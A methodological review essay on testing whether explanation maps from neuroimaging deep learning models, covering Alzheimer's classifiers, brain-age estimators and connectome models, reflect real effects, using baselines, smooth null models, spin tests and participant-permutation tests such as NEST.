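A linear model is the next baseline, but its score depends on which map represents it. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, report the same overlaps as the earlier paper for the three heatmap methods. For the linear model, they report 0.363 using SVM activation patterns, compared with 0.479 using SVM weights in the earlier paper. Using activation patterns increases LRP's lead over the linear model from 0.02 to 0.14. The lower score is surprising, because activation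 patterns are meant to show where the signal is and should resemble group differences more closely than weights do.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the SVM's lower overlap that deep networks can learn more meaningful representations than linear models. But the networks' heatmaps were averaged over 502 people and five trained networks, which reduces noise. An SVM has the same weights for everyone, so averaging over people would not change its map. A fairer comparison would apply one explanation method, such as Integrated Gradients, to both models and average each over the same five training runs.

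The last baseline applies the random-weights test to the overlap score, with the same averaging and the same search for the best settings. If untrained networks score between 0.45 and 0.52, most of a trained network's overlap of 0.55 comes from the anatomy visible in every scan and from how the maps are processed. Networks trained on shuffled diagnoses would make the comparison stricter.

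## Checking maps from brain-age models

Maps from a model that estimates age are harder to check than maps from a dementia classifier. Alzheimer's disease starts in particular regions, so a map of an early case can be checked against them. But ageing affects most of the brain, so there is probably published evidence of age-related change in whatever region a map highlights. *Regional Brain Volume Variation Across Adulthood*, for example, measured nine structures deep in the brain and found that their volumes were broadly smaller in older people.

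These changes also occur together, so a network can estimate age from many different parts of the brain. Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-Modal Neuroimaging*, trained some networks on whole-brain images and others on images restricted to certain regions. The average error was between 3.4 and 3.9 years in every case. Kan, Jones and Oishi (2025), in *OpenMAP-BrainAge*, obtained an error of 3.6 years with a standard convolutional network given the whole scan, and 3.8 years with one given only a slab from the middle. Two equally accurate networks could therefore rely on different regions, and their maps could differ even if each map correctly showed what its network used.

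### Different models, different regions

Two other studies show how far the published regions can vary. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (Sun, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) estimated age from maps of how strongly activity in each part of the brain correlates with activity in the hippocampus. *Graph Neural Network Reveals the Cortical Morphology of Local Brain Aging* (Anderson, Jomsky and colleagues, 2026) used a graph network to estimate a separate age for each of about 82,000 points on the cortex, based on features such as thickness and folding. It did not compute saliency.

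| Study | People | How it located ageing | Main regions | Support cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues, 2022 | 2,637 people aged 18–82 | LRP | Ventricles, fluid spaces around the brain, white matter lesions, tissue loss throughout the brain | Known signs of ageing, which a 2025 follow-up measured |
| Kan and colleagues | Healthy people aged 42–95 (4,630 training scans) | Gradients, divided by the volume of each region | Internal capsule, ventricles, other white matter, caudate, thalamus | Studies in which these structures change with age |
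| Sun and colleagues | 708 people aged 36–90 | LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that combines several layers | Precuneus, cuneus, posterior cingulate, parahippocampal cortex, parts of the left parietal and right temporal lobes | Studies of healthy ageing and age-related disease |
| Anderson and colleagues | Healthy people aged 19–100 (14,423 training scans) | A separate age estimate for each point | Association cortex | Studies of how the thickness and shape of the cortex change with age |

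Much of the variation between the maps comes from what the networks received as input, not from disagreement about ageing. The ventricles contain fluid rather than neurons, so they are of little use to a network trained on correlated activity. Anderson and colleagues used only the cortex. Hofmann and colleagues included FLAIR scans, which make white matter lesions easy to see.

The 2022 study and *OpenMAP-BrainAge* are easier to compare because both used structural scans of cortex and deep tissue. Both highlighted the ventricles, but the four highest-ranked regions in *OpenMAP-BrainAge* were all parts of the internal capsule, a band of white matter deep in each hemisphere. The input may have contributed to this. Kan and colleagues gave their network three slabs, each 6 cm thick, cut through the middle of the brain in three directions. The internal capsule lies in all three slabs, while much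 of the outer cortex lies in two or fewer, so the network had more opportunities to use deep structures.

Kan and colleagues support their result by showing that the internal capsule shrinks with age in their own data. The correlations were −0.21 for the front part and −0.27 for the rear part, so age accounts for only 4% and 7% of the variation in volume. The shrinkage is consistent with the map, but it doesn't explain why the internal capsule ranks above everything else.

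Sun and colleagues compared their saliency map with the average connectivity map that the network received. Some strongly connected regions, such as part of the prefrontal cortex, were not salient, so the explanation method was not simply highlighting regions with high input values. They also compared the saliency map with an ordinary linear analysis of age. The two overlapped in the parahippocampal cortex, but the saliency map also highlighted the precuneus, cuneus and posterior cingulate. They took these additional regions as evidence that the network had learned non-linear effects of age. Adding curved terms to a regression did improve its fit in these regions, but LayerCAM could also have highlighted some of them by mistake. The comparison with the linear analysis can't count against the saliency map if overlap is treated as support and a lack of overlap as a new finding.

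### Comparing relevance with measured signs of ageing

Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, made the more specific prediction that LRP relevance in a region would be higher in people whose tissue there was thinner or smaller. They tested this in 1,855 people and reported results for the whole brain to avoid selecting only the regions that fitted the prediction.

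The strongest correlation was between the volume of the right lateral ventricle and the relevance there (0.69). In 42 of 68 cortical regions, relevance was significantly higher in people with thinner cortex (average correlation −0.20).

These correlations aren't adjusted for age, and age could produce many of them. Hofmann and colleagues set up their networks so that a person's total relevance is roughly the estimated age minus the sample's average age. If every region received a fixed share of that total, relevance in every region would rise with estimated age and therefore correlate with anything else that changes with age. If age had a correlation of −0.4 with cortical thickness and 0.5 with relevance, age alone would produce a correlation of −0.20 between thickness and relevance, the same as the average in the study.

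The ventricle result is probably more robust. If ventricle volume correlated with age at 0.6 and relevance correlated with age at 0.7, age alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between them, and adjusting the observed 0.69 for age would leave 0.47. Reporting this adjusted figure for each region would show how closely the map reflects differences between people of the same age.

One prediction failed. Hofmann and colleagues expected high relevance in perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, because these became more extensive with age (a correlation of 0.40). On T1 scans, relevance was no higher there than in the rest of the brain. Fluid often has a value of zero on these scans, and LRP gives no relevance to voxels with that value, so the team also checked the tissue around the spaces and again found no increase. On FLAIR scans, relevance in the spaces was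 above the whole-brain average but did not pass a stricter comparison. The network may not have relied on the spaces because white matter lesions, which often occur with them, already provided the same information.

There is little agreement on what counts as a correct map, as results for the cerebellum show. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, it had the strongest correlation between volume and relevance (−0.52) apart from the ventricles, although earlier work had found that it shrinks less with age than the hippocampus does. They suggest that researchers may have underestimated its role in ageing, or that their software measured it poorly. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, cites the same result as an example of incorrect attribution. But Siegel and colleagues count the cerebellum as a correct answer in their test for brain-age maps.

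### Scoring maps against 17 markers of ageing

Siegel and colleagues developed that test in their study comparing explanation methods on tasks with known answers. They trained a network on 27,513 healthy people from UK Biobank and computed maps for another 1,172. For each person, they ranked 101 regions by saliency and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 markers from an earlier study of ageing by Walhovd and colleagues. They report a high overlap for SmoothGrad. The overlap shows that the maps are plausible, as Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot show that they are faithful.

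A random ranking would also match some of the markers. The expected number is

$$17\times\frac{17}{101}\approx 2.9$$

or about 17% of the list. If all rankings were equally likely, six or more matches would occur about 4% of the time. The scoring procedure includes no such baseline, and the true chance level is probably higher.

One reason is that the list includes the whole cerebral cortex and the whole of the cerebral white matter. Siegel and colleagues scored each region by the 99th percentile of its voxels, so a bright spot covering just over 1% of the cortex is enough to give the entire cortex a high score. Almost any map with large bright patches in both tissues would therefore match these two markers. If we count them as certain, the expected number of matches rises to

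$$2+15\times\frac{15}{99}\approx 4.3$$

or 25%.

The other 15 markers are mostly fluid spaces and structures deep in the brain, such as the ventricles, thalamus and caudate. Most of the 84 regions not on the list are individual folds of the cortex. A map that highlights one blurred area in the centre of the brain would therefore match many markers, even if it came from an untrained network.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a map's smoothness matters. Suppose there are 100 regions in 25 neighbourhoods of four, and the 16 markers fill four of these neighbourhoods. A map that highlights 16 regions independently of one another will match eight or more markers by chance about once in 2,000 times. A map so smooth that it highlights four whole neighbourhoods will do so about 11% of the time. Both kinds of map match 2.6 markers on average, but the number of matches varies much more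 for the smooth map.

A suitable null model therefore has to be as smooth as the saliency maps. Researchers can fill a brain-shaped volume with random noise, blur it until it is as smooth as the real maps, rank the regions in the same way and count the matches. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of matches expected by chance, including the effect of the two very large regions. Researchers can also compare the real maps with maps from networks with random weights, because these also contain the edges and contrasts of real scans.

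The list also needs checking because it includes the brain stem. According to *Improving Accuracy of Brainstem MRI Volumetry*, Walhovd and colleagues found age-related volume differences in every structure they examined except the brain stem. A method that highlights the brain stem merely because it has sharp borders, as LRP tends to do, would still be counted as correct. A better reference would rank regions by how strongly each changes with age, so that a map could not score well just by avoiding the folds of the cortex.

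### Comparing architectures and masking the ventricles

If networks with different designs rely on the same regions, that reliance is less likely to be a quirk of one design. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026), in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, computed LRP maps for two publicly available networks, Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, using scans of healthy people from the same four collections. With each collection weighted equally, the average error was 3.9 years for Pyment and 3.7 years for BrainAgeNeXt.

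Overall, the two networks shared four of their top five regions: both lateral ventricles, the third ventricle and the right thalamus. Two random lists of five would usually share none. Agreement was weaker in some collections. The lists shared only two regions in ADNI, which has the oldest participants, and only two in the youngest collection. In ADNI, BrainAgeNeXt gave its highest scores to the cerebellum.

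LRP often highlights the ventricles even when a task doesn't depend on them, so the explanation method may have produced part of the agreement. Computing SmoothGrad maps for the same networks would help to test this, as would computing LRP maps for both networks with random weights. If the untrained versions also shared four of their top five regions, the agreement would be weak evidence of what the trained networks had learned.

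Researchers can test more directly whether brain-age models need the ventricles by masking the ventricles in every scan and training a new network on the masked scans. A mask that covers everyone's ventricles will also remove some surrounding tissue, so they should train a second network on scans with a mask of the same size elsewhere for comparison.

The error may rise very little, since networks do well with only part of the brain. The map should still change, because saliency should move to whatever the new network uses instead. If saliency stays concentrated around the hole, the network may be using the tissue there, or the explanation method may be responding to the hole's edge. Maps from the network with the hole elsewhere would help distinguish these cases.

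Researchers can instead test the original network by replacing the ventricles in an older person's scan with a younger person's and measuring how many years its age estimate falls.

### Explaining age and explaining a brain-age gap

Most clinical interest is in the brain-age gap, the difference between a person's estimated and actual age. Sihag, Mateos and Ribeiro (2025), in *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models*, describe how researchers calculate it. They train a model on healthy people, whose estimates $\hat y$ tend to be too high for the young and too low for the old. They then fit a straight line to the errors as a function of actual age $y$, and subtract it:

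$$\text{gap}=\hat y-(\omega y+\varrho)-y$$

Here $\omega$ and $\varrho$ are the slope and intercept of the line. In one example, the average gap was 0 years in healthy people, 1.2 in people with mild cognitive impairment and 4.7 in people with Alzheimer's disease.

Sihag and colleagues point out that predicting age more accurately does not guarantee a more useful gap. For example, a model that predicted everyone's age perfectly, including that of patients, would give everyone a gap of zero.

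The regions that explain an age estimate can also differ from those that explain the gap. Suppose a simplified model estimates age as $60+8v+2h$, where $v$ is the enlargement of the ventricles and $h$ is the shrinkage of the hippocampus, both relative to a typical 60-year-old. The table compares a healthy person and a patient, both aged 70.

| | Healthy person | Patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
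| Ventricles ($8v$) | 8.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Hippocampus ($2h$) | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Estimated age | 70.0 | 75.8 | 5.8 |

The ventricles contribute most to the patient's estimated brain age of 75.8 years, so they rank first on a map of contributions. But they contribute almost as much in a healthy person of the same age. The hippocampus accounts for 5.0 of the 5.8 years by which the patient's brain looks too old.

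A gradient map is even less informative here. The gradients are 8 and 2 for both people, so SmoothGrad gives them identical maps. In a real network the gradients can differ between people, but they still measure how sensitive the estimate is to each input rather than how much each input contributes to it. To explain the gap, researchers need to compare the patient with healthy people of the same age. They can, for example, use the average scan of such people as the reference image for a method like Integrated Gradients, which then divides the difference between the model's estimates for the two scans among the voxels.

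In *OpenMAP-BrainAge*, Kan and colleagues report average brain-age gaps of 0.2 years in healthy people and 6.1 years in people with Alzheimer's disease. But they computed the gradient maps on healthy participants, so the prominence of the internal capsule in those maps doesn't explain why the patients' brains looked old.

Anderson and colleagues came closer to explaining the gap by subtracting the local gaps of healthy people from those of patients. The healthy group showed ageing mainly in the association cortex. The extra ageing in Alzheimer's disease covered the whole cortex but was especially strong in the medial temporal lobe. In mild cognitive impairment, it was strongest in the parahippocampal gyrus. The patients with Alzheimer's disease and the healthy people had nearly the same average age (76.1 and 75.7), so most of the effect of normal ageing should cancel out.

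The pattern in healthy people is less certain because of how Anderson and colleagues corrected for age. The network tends to predict the average age in its training data, 65.7, for areas of the cortex that carry little information about age. In a 76-year-old, those areas will look about ten years too young. The team applied a single average correction to the entire cortex, so areas that predict age poorly can still look younger than areas that predict it well. Some of the apparent ageing of the association cortex could arise this way.

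They also tested which features separated the disease from normal ageing. They set one feature at a time to its average value in the training data and calculated how much the age estimates changed in patients and in healthy people. The difference between these two changes shows how much the feature contributes to the patients' extra age. Folding and the contrast between grey and white matter contributed more to the extra age in Alzheimer's disease than to normal ageing. Contrast can depend on the scanner, so this result would be more convincing if it held among patients and controls scanned at the same site.

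### Two accounts of the same patients

Siegel and colleagues compared people with multiple sclerosis and healthy controls to try to explain a brain-age gap. They estimated age from FLAIR scans and matched the patients to controls on age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. They kept only positive scores, which they interpreted as marking features that made a person look older.

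LRP gave higher scores to the area around the patients' ventricles, which suggests that the network wrongly treated enlargement caused by the disease as a sign of ageing. SmoothGrad gave the area lower scores, which suggests that the network had learned to discount the enlargement. Siegel and colleagues speculate that it could have learned this from people in the training data whose disease was undiagnosed or at an early stage. They argue that the two accounts can't both be true.

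The maps may be less contradictory than they look, because SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the age estimate is to small changes in the scan. Enlarged ventricles could add several years to the estimate even if a little more enlargement would hardly change it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Input × Gradient and DeepLift, which measure contributions to the estimate, agreed with SmoothGrad.

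Scaling could also have contributed, because the team divided each person's map by its own 99th percentile. Higher scores for lesions elsewhere in a patient's brain would then make the ventricles look less important. SmoothGrad's success on tasks with known answers is a reason to trust it more than LRP, but none of those tasks involved explaining a gap. Replacing each patient's ventricles with those of the matched control would test the two accounts directly. If LRP is right, the patients' estimated ages should fall substantially.

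### Predicting later decline

Even a correct explanation of a gap may not show that someone's brain is ageing quickly. Some people have had a small hippocampus all their lives. *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life* reports that a smaller volume in an age-sensitive region does not mean a person has lost more tissue there than others. A network given only one scan of a person may count a lifelong difference as accelerated ageing.

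Repeated measurements can help to distinguish the two. Researchers could compute a map from a first scan and test whether it predicts decline over the following years:

$$\text{decline}=b_0+b_1\,\text{age}+b_2\,\text{gap}+b_3\,\text{volume}+b_4\,\text{saliency}$$

Decline could be tissue loss in a region or a fall in memory scores. Volume and saliency both refer to one region on the first scan, and researchers should choose that region in advance. If $b_4$ is close to zero, the map adds no information about decline beyond the person's age, the overall gap and the region's volume. Researchers should fit the equation in one group of people and check its predictions in another.

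Anderson and colleagues found that larger local gaps were associated with worse scores on cognitive tests. They adjusted for age, sex and education, but not for the overall gap, so the result doesn't show that local gaps are more useful than the overall gap. It also doesn't show who will decline next, because the association is with current test scores.

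## Testing whether connectome patterns match known brain networks

A model that works on connectomes gives a score to each brain region or to each connection between regions, rather than producing an image of the brain. An atlas of 500 regions has 124,750 possible connections. To compare so many scores with known neuroscience, researchers usually summarise them by canonical network, name the highest-scoring networks, and cite earlier studies of those networks.

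### Averaging regions into seven networks

Most papers use a set of seven networks that Yeo and colleagues published in 2011. They clustered regions of the cortex by their patterns of functional connectivity in a large group of people. The result was a visual network, a somatomotor network (touch and movement), dorsal and ventral attention networks, a limbic network, a frontoparietal network (control of demanding tasks) and the default mode network (memory and inward-directed thought). Summarising a model's scores by these networks, or module-level projection, takes five steps:

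1. Give every region a score. If the model scores connections, add up the scores of all the connections that a region has.
2. Average each region's score over the people in a group. To study a disease, subtract the controls' average from the patients'.
3. Look up which of the seven networks each region belongs to.
4. Average the scores within each network.
5. Rank the networks and name the top two or three.

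Averaging reduces noise. If the errors in different regions were independent, an average over 50 regions would have about a seventh of the error of a single region. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring regions share some of their errors. The projection also lets readers compare studies that used different atlases, because they can understand "the default mode network" without seeing a list of 500 region labels.

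Averaging scores across a network can hide opposite effects within it. If a disease raises the scores in the back half of a network and lowers them by the same amount in the front half, the network's average doesn't change, so the network can rank last even if its regions show the strongest effects.

The seven networks also leave out everything below the cortex, including the hippocampus. *LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) derived simple rules for recognising Alzheimer's disease from the structural connectomes of 152 patients and 152 matched controls. Every run produced rules about the connection between the left temporal pole and the left hippocampus, but the seven networks include only the temporal pole end of that connection. *IMG-GCN* (Xia, Chan and colleagues) avoided this problem by adding an eighth, subcortical module, without which it would have missed its main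 result. In its model of Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells deep in the brain, the most discriminative interactions were between subcortical structure and activity in many other networks.

### The effect of network size

The seven networks differ greatly in size. The table shows how many regions each one has in the 400-region Schaefer atlas, which assigns every region to one network. The third column gives the number we would expect among 80 regions drawn at random. The last column shows how much a network's average would vary by chance, relative to the default mode network's, if the regions' errors were independent.

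| Network | Regions | Expected in a random top 80 | Relative noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode | 91 | 18.2 | 1.0 |
| Somatomotor | 77 | 15.4 | 1.1 |
| Visual | 61 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| Frontoparietal | 52 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Ventral attention | 47 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Dorsal attention | 46 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Limbic | 26 | 5.2 | 1.9 |

Counting high-scoring regions favours larger networks, including the default mode network, which dementia researchers most often hope to find. Averaging the scores within each network favours smaller ones instead. If every score were independent noise, the limbic network would have the highest average about 22% of the time and the default mode network about 9%. If all seven networks were the same size, each would have the highest average about 14% of the time.

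*Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* (2025) corrects counts for size with a measure called fold enrichment:

$$\text{fold}=\frac{k/n}{K/N}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ highlighted regions lie in the network, which has $K$ of the atlas's $N$ regions. Suppose a map highlights 80 of the 400 regions, 20 of them in the default mode network and 10 in the limbic network. The default mode network has twice as many highlighted regions, but its fold enrichment is only 1.1, compared with 1.9 for the limbic network. Chance would give a value of 1 on average. The formula doesn't show how far above 1 a value must be to be meaningful, which depends on how smooth the map is.

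### A model that couples structure and function

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) make a typical argument from canonical networks in *Hierarchical Multiscale Structure-Function Coupling for Brain Connectome Integration*. Their model takes a structural and a functional connectome for each person, keeping only the strongest 20% of the functional connections. It groups the regions of each connectome into communities, then calculates attention weights between the structural and functional communities. Chen and colleagues interpret these weights as the strength of the coupling between the brain's wiring and its activity. A classifier uses the combined result.

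For dementia, they used 72 healthy controls and 67 patients from ADNI, with 500 cortical regions per person. Their model reached an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of eleven competing models, which amounts to about three more people classified correctly. They also report that the model identified 69% of the patients and correctly classified 81% of the controls as healthy. With these group sizes, those two rates imply an accuracy of about 0.75, so the published figures aren't quite consistent.

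To study ageing, they trained the model to estimate age in 3,000 people from UK Biobank, then compared the coupling in 900 people aged 40–50 with that in 1,058 people aged 60–70. The largest differences between the age groups were in the limbic, default mode and dorsal attention networks. In ADNI, the largest differences between patients and controls were in the visual, frontoparietal and default mode networks.

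Chen and colleagues conclude that the model captures "biologically meaningful structure–function relationships". Their two main reasons are that the differences look similar whether mapped by region or by community, and that earlier studies had linked the networks involved to ageing or dementia.

### Agreement between two maps of the same data

To compare the regional map with the community map, Chen and colleagues listed the regions with the largest differences in each and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap exceeded 50% for the top 100 regions (20%) in ageing and the top 150 regions (30%) in dementia.

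Chen and colleagues computed the community map from the regional one by combining the values of the regions in each community, so the two maps would agree to some extent even if the regional values were meaningless. Random lists are therefore the wrong comparison for judging their overlap. Two random lists of 100 regions out of 500 would overlap by about 20%, and two lists of 150 by about 30%.

We can estimate how much the two maps would overlap from noise alone. The model's settings give 60 communities for 500 regions, or about eight regions each. Suppose the final map uses communities of this size and gives each region its community's average, and that the regional differences are only noise, normally distributed. The expected overlap is then 35% for the top 20% of regions and 45% for the top 30%. Noise in brain data is usually similar in regions that work together. If the values of regions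 in the same community have a correlation of 0.3, the expected overlaps rise to 51% and 59%, about what the paper reports. The similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence that either one reflects ageing or dementia.

The colours of the maps are no more informative about the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues rescaled each difference map to run from 0 to 1:

$$d'=\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

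After rescaling, a map whose differences range from 0 to 0.001 looks the same as one whose differences range from 0 to 0.5. Even a comparison of two random groups of healthy controls would give a score of 1 to the region with the largest difference. If the differences can be negative, the rescaling also moves the point of no difference. In a map running from −0.02 to 0.02, a region that doesn't differ between the groups gets a score of 0.5. Printing the original differences with confidence intervals would solve these problems.

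The model also favours communities by design. In the first stage of training, it adjusts the communities to increase a quantity called modularity. In a simplified form, where each region belongs to exactly one community, this is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same community}}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between regions $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the total strength of region $i$'s connections, and $2m$ is the sum of these totals over all regions. The second term in the brackets is the connection strength we would expect if regions connected at random in proportion to their totals. $Q$ is high when regions in the same community have stronger connections than that.

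This first stage doesn't use the diagnoses. Yeo and colleagues also found their seven networks by grouping regions according to functional connectivity, so communities learned this way from functional connectomes will probably resemble those networks in both healthy and ill people. A pattern that is smooth within networks therefore partly reflects how the communities were learned.

### How many networks would have counted

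The other argument is that the networks match earlier research. Across the two analyses, Chen and colleagues report notable differences in five of the seven networks (all except the somatomotor and ventral attention networks) and describe the results as consistent with the literature.

If those five count as hits, three networks drawn at random will always include at least one hit. They will include at least two in 30 of the 35 possible draws (86%), and all three will be hits in 10 (29%). These figures may understate how often random draws would produce hits, because the list of acceptable networks comes from the model's own results. A paper that had found the ventral attention network might well have cited studies in support of it too, since people readily see support for what they already expect.

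Of the five networks, the default mode network has the best-supported link to Alzheimer's disease. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, a review of graph models in dementia, Tewari, Le and colleagues (2025) describe its early disruption as a hallmark of the disease before symptoms appear. But they also list two of its main hubs, the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, among the regions affected in vascular dementia and in dementia with Parkinson's disease. The network also stands out in healthy ageing in Chen and colleagues' results. A high score in the default mode network is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something specific to Alzheimer's disease.

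A prediction is harder to satisfy by chance if it specifies the order of the networks and includes some that should rank low. For example, a team could predict that the default mode network will differ more between patients and age-matched controls than between younger and older healthy adults, and that the somatomotor network will rank in the bottom three for dementia.

### The spin test

Significance tests can replace judgements about whether a network "stands out", but they need a suitable null model. The simplest is to shuffle the scores among regions and count how often a network scores as highly as it did in the real map. But shuffling ignores the smoothness of real maps, and that smoothness makes large chance matches more common, as it did for the markers of ageing.

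The spin test preserves the smoothness. Researchers carry it out as follows:

1. Calculate how well the map matches the network, for example by correlating the scores with a second map that is 1 inside the network and 0 outside.
2. Inflate the folded surface of the cortex into a sphere, so that every point has a position on it.
3. Rotate one of the two maps by a random amount. It keeps its size, shape and smoothness but now lies over different parts of the brain.
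4. Calculate the match again, and repeat with about 1,000 rotations.
5. Count how often a rotated map matches at least as well as the original. This proportion is the p-value.

The test corrects for the size and shape of a network, which fold enrichment alone doesn't fully do. But it works only on the surface of the cortex, since the hippocampus and other deep structures aren't on the sphere. It also assumes that the map is about equally smooth everywhere.

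A more basic difficulty is that noise in brain data can follow the networks. Activity in regions of the same network rises and falls together, so a chance difference between two groups of people that affects one region tends to affect the others. The real network then fits the noise better than a rotated network whose borders run across several real ones. The spin test can therefore correctly detect that a map aligns with the networks even when the map has nothing to do with the disease.

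### Permuting people instead of maps

Weinstein, Vandekar and colleagues (2024), in *Network enrichment significance testing in brain–phenotype association studies*, propose a test called NEST that permutes participants instead of brain locations. They adapted it from genetics, where researchers use a similar method to find out whether a set of genes is associated with a disease. It involves six steps:

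1. At every location $v$, calculate a signed measure $T_v$ of the association between the brain measurement and a characteristic of the participants, such as age or diagnosis.
2. Sort the locations from the strongest positive association to the strongest negative one.
3. Go down the list with a running sum that starts at 0. At each location inside the network, add $|T_v|$ divided by the total of $|T|$ over the whole network. At each location outside, subtract 1 divided by the number of outside locations.
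4. Take the largest distance from 0 that the running sum reaches. This is the enrichment score, $ES$.
5. Shuffle the characteristic among the participants, and repeat everything from the first step. Do this $K$ times.
6. Calculate the p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with } ES_k>ES_{\text{observed}}}{K+1}$$

Suppose six locations have associations of 5, 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2, and a network contains two of them. If the network contains the 5 and the 4, the running sum rises by 5/9 and then by 4/9, so the enrichment score is 1. If it contains the 4 and the −1, the sum goes from 0 to −0.25, 0.55, 0.30, 0.05, 0.25 and back to 0, which gives a score of 0.55.

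Each shuffle creates a new map from the same brains, with the same smoothness and the same tendency of regions in a network to vary together. If noise alone tends to produce enriched networks, they will also appear in the shuffled maps.

Weinstein and colleagues compared the methods on scans of people aged 8 to 21. They shuffled the participants' age and sex so that no real association remained, drew groups of 50 to 300 people, and tested the seven networks at a significance level of 5%. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. With a reliable test, about 5% of runs should show an enriched network.

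| Method | What it randomises | False positives, cortical thickness | False positives, task activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin test | Position of the network on the cortex | 3.7–14.9% | 10.5–43.2% |
| NEST | Participants | about 5% | about 5% |

A third method, FastGSEA, shuffles the network labels among locations. Its false positive rate ranged from 29.1% to 82.6% across both kinds of data. The rates were higher for task activity than for thickness, and Weinstein and colleagues suspect this is because the activity maps were smoother. Connectome models also use functional MRI, so they may face a similar problem, although correlations between regions at rest are a different measurement from task activity.

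The spin test and NEST have different null hypotheses. The spin test compares one map with a network and with rotations of that network, while NEST tests whether an association across people is stronger inside the network than outside it. The simulations counted any positive finding as an error when NEST's null hypothesis was true. They therefore evaluated the spin test on a hypothesis it was not designed to test, so these results don't show that it is broken. But claims about dementia usually concern associations across people, and papers often use the spin test to support them. The spin test is still useful when only a published map is available and nobody can permute the participants.

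NEST can miss a network in which some regions have positive associations and others negative ones, and it needs a large sample. When Weinstein and colleagues tested the real effect of age on cortical thickness, NEST detected enrichment of the default mode network in 98% of samples of 100 people, but enrichment of the ventral attention network in only 49%. With 200 people, the second figure rose to 74%. The ADNI sample of Chen and colleagues is between these sizes, so a non-significant result in such a sample may be only weak evidence that a network isn't enriched.

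### Permutation with a trained network

NEST assumes that the value at each location is a measurement, such as thickness. A neural network's scores depend on its training, so researchers can permute the participants in two ways.

The test takes less compute if researchers keep the trained network fixed. They compute regional scores for people who were not in its training data, treat the scores as measurements, and calculate how they differ between patients and controls. They then shuffle the diagnoses among these people and run the rest of NEST. If the scores come from five networks trained in cross-validation, researchers should standardise the scores separately for each network and shuffle diagnoses only among people tested on the same network. If the explanation method gives higher scores in all regions to people whom the network classifies as ill, they should also divide each person's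 scores by their total.

This test shows whether the trained model's scores differ between patients and controls mainly in the named brain network. It doesn't show whether the model had to learn about dementia to produce that difference, because any processing of the scans, even by an untrained model, can yield values that differ between the two groups.

A more compute-intensive test is to shuffle the diagnoses before training. For each shuffle, researchers train a new network, compute its scores, and calculate the enrichment score with the same shuffled diagnoses. The real result has to exceed the enrichment that the model's design, the atlas and the smoothness of the data produce without true labels. The number of shuffles depends on the p-value researchers need. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. To test seven networks with a simple correction for multiple tests,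 they need a p-value of 0.05/7, which takes at least 139 shuffles. With five-fold cross-validation, that means 695 training runs, plus the original five.

That is often feasible, because connectome models are small and the datasets contain few people. In a model like that of Chen and colleagues, researchers can also save time by running the first training stage only once for each fold, since it doesn't use the diagnoses and shuffling them can't change its result. If the full procedure is still too slow, even 19 shuffles would show whether the default mode network ranks first regardless of the labels.

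### Networks that share only a name

Even a significant match depends on the atlas. Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025), in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, compared 16 widely used atlases, which divide the brain into 7 to 25 networks. They also describe an earlier survey in which researchers named networks from pictures. Agreement was high for the somatomotor (97%), default mode (93%) and visual (92%) networks, but lower for others, such as those called salience or frontoparietal.

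The name "salience" is the clearest example of the problem, because four atlases use it for areas that hardly overlap. Conversely, one well-known set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes is called "frontoparietal", "control" or "central executive". Two papers that both report changes in the salience network may therefore have found effects in different parts of the brain, and papers that use different names may have found the same thing.

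This affects three of the five networks in Chen and colleagues' results. Atlases differ mainly in what they call the frontoparietal network. In some atlases, the dorsal attention network overlaps with areas that others label as visual or premotor. The limbic network is the least certain. When Kong and colleagues compared the 17-network version of Yeo's atlas with one by Gordon and colleagues, the orbitofrontal half of the limbic network matched nothing in Gordon's. Many atlases leave that area unlabelled because functional MRI loses much of its signal there. A finding that ageing affects "the limbic network" could therefore concern an area that has poor data and isn't a network in another atlas.

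To deal with this, Kong and colleagues built the Network Correspondence Toolbox. Researchers give it a map and choose several atlases. The toolbox calculates the Dice overlap between the map and every network in each atlas, and runs a spin test with 1,000 rotations for each. In one example, a map of brain activity during a working memory task matched frontoparietal networks in several atlases. In another, a map from a task about other people's thoughts matched "ventral attention" in one atlas and "language" in another. Kong and colleagues advise great caution in attaching any network name to a map like that.

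The toolbox is easy to use and would improve most papers on connectome models, but it shares the limits of the methods it combines. The spin test can detect alignment that comes from noise. Dice overlap depends on size, so a map of 80 regions that includes the whole limbic network and 54 other regions scores only 0.49 for that network. Even a match with the right network in every atlas would not show that the model uses that network to recognise dementia. Researchers could reasonably use the toolbox to name a pattern, and participant permutation to test whether the pattern is related to the disease.

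### Whether graph networks beat simpler models

Graph networks mix values between connected brain regions, a step called message passing. Researchers often justify using these models by pointing out that the brain is a network. Message passing mostly doesn't seem to improve predictions on functional connectomes. If it did, that would be some evidence that the structure of the graph matters for the task.

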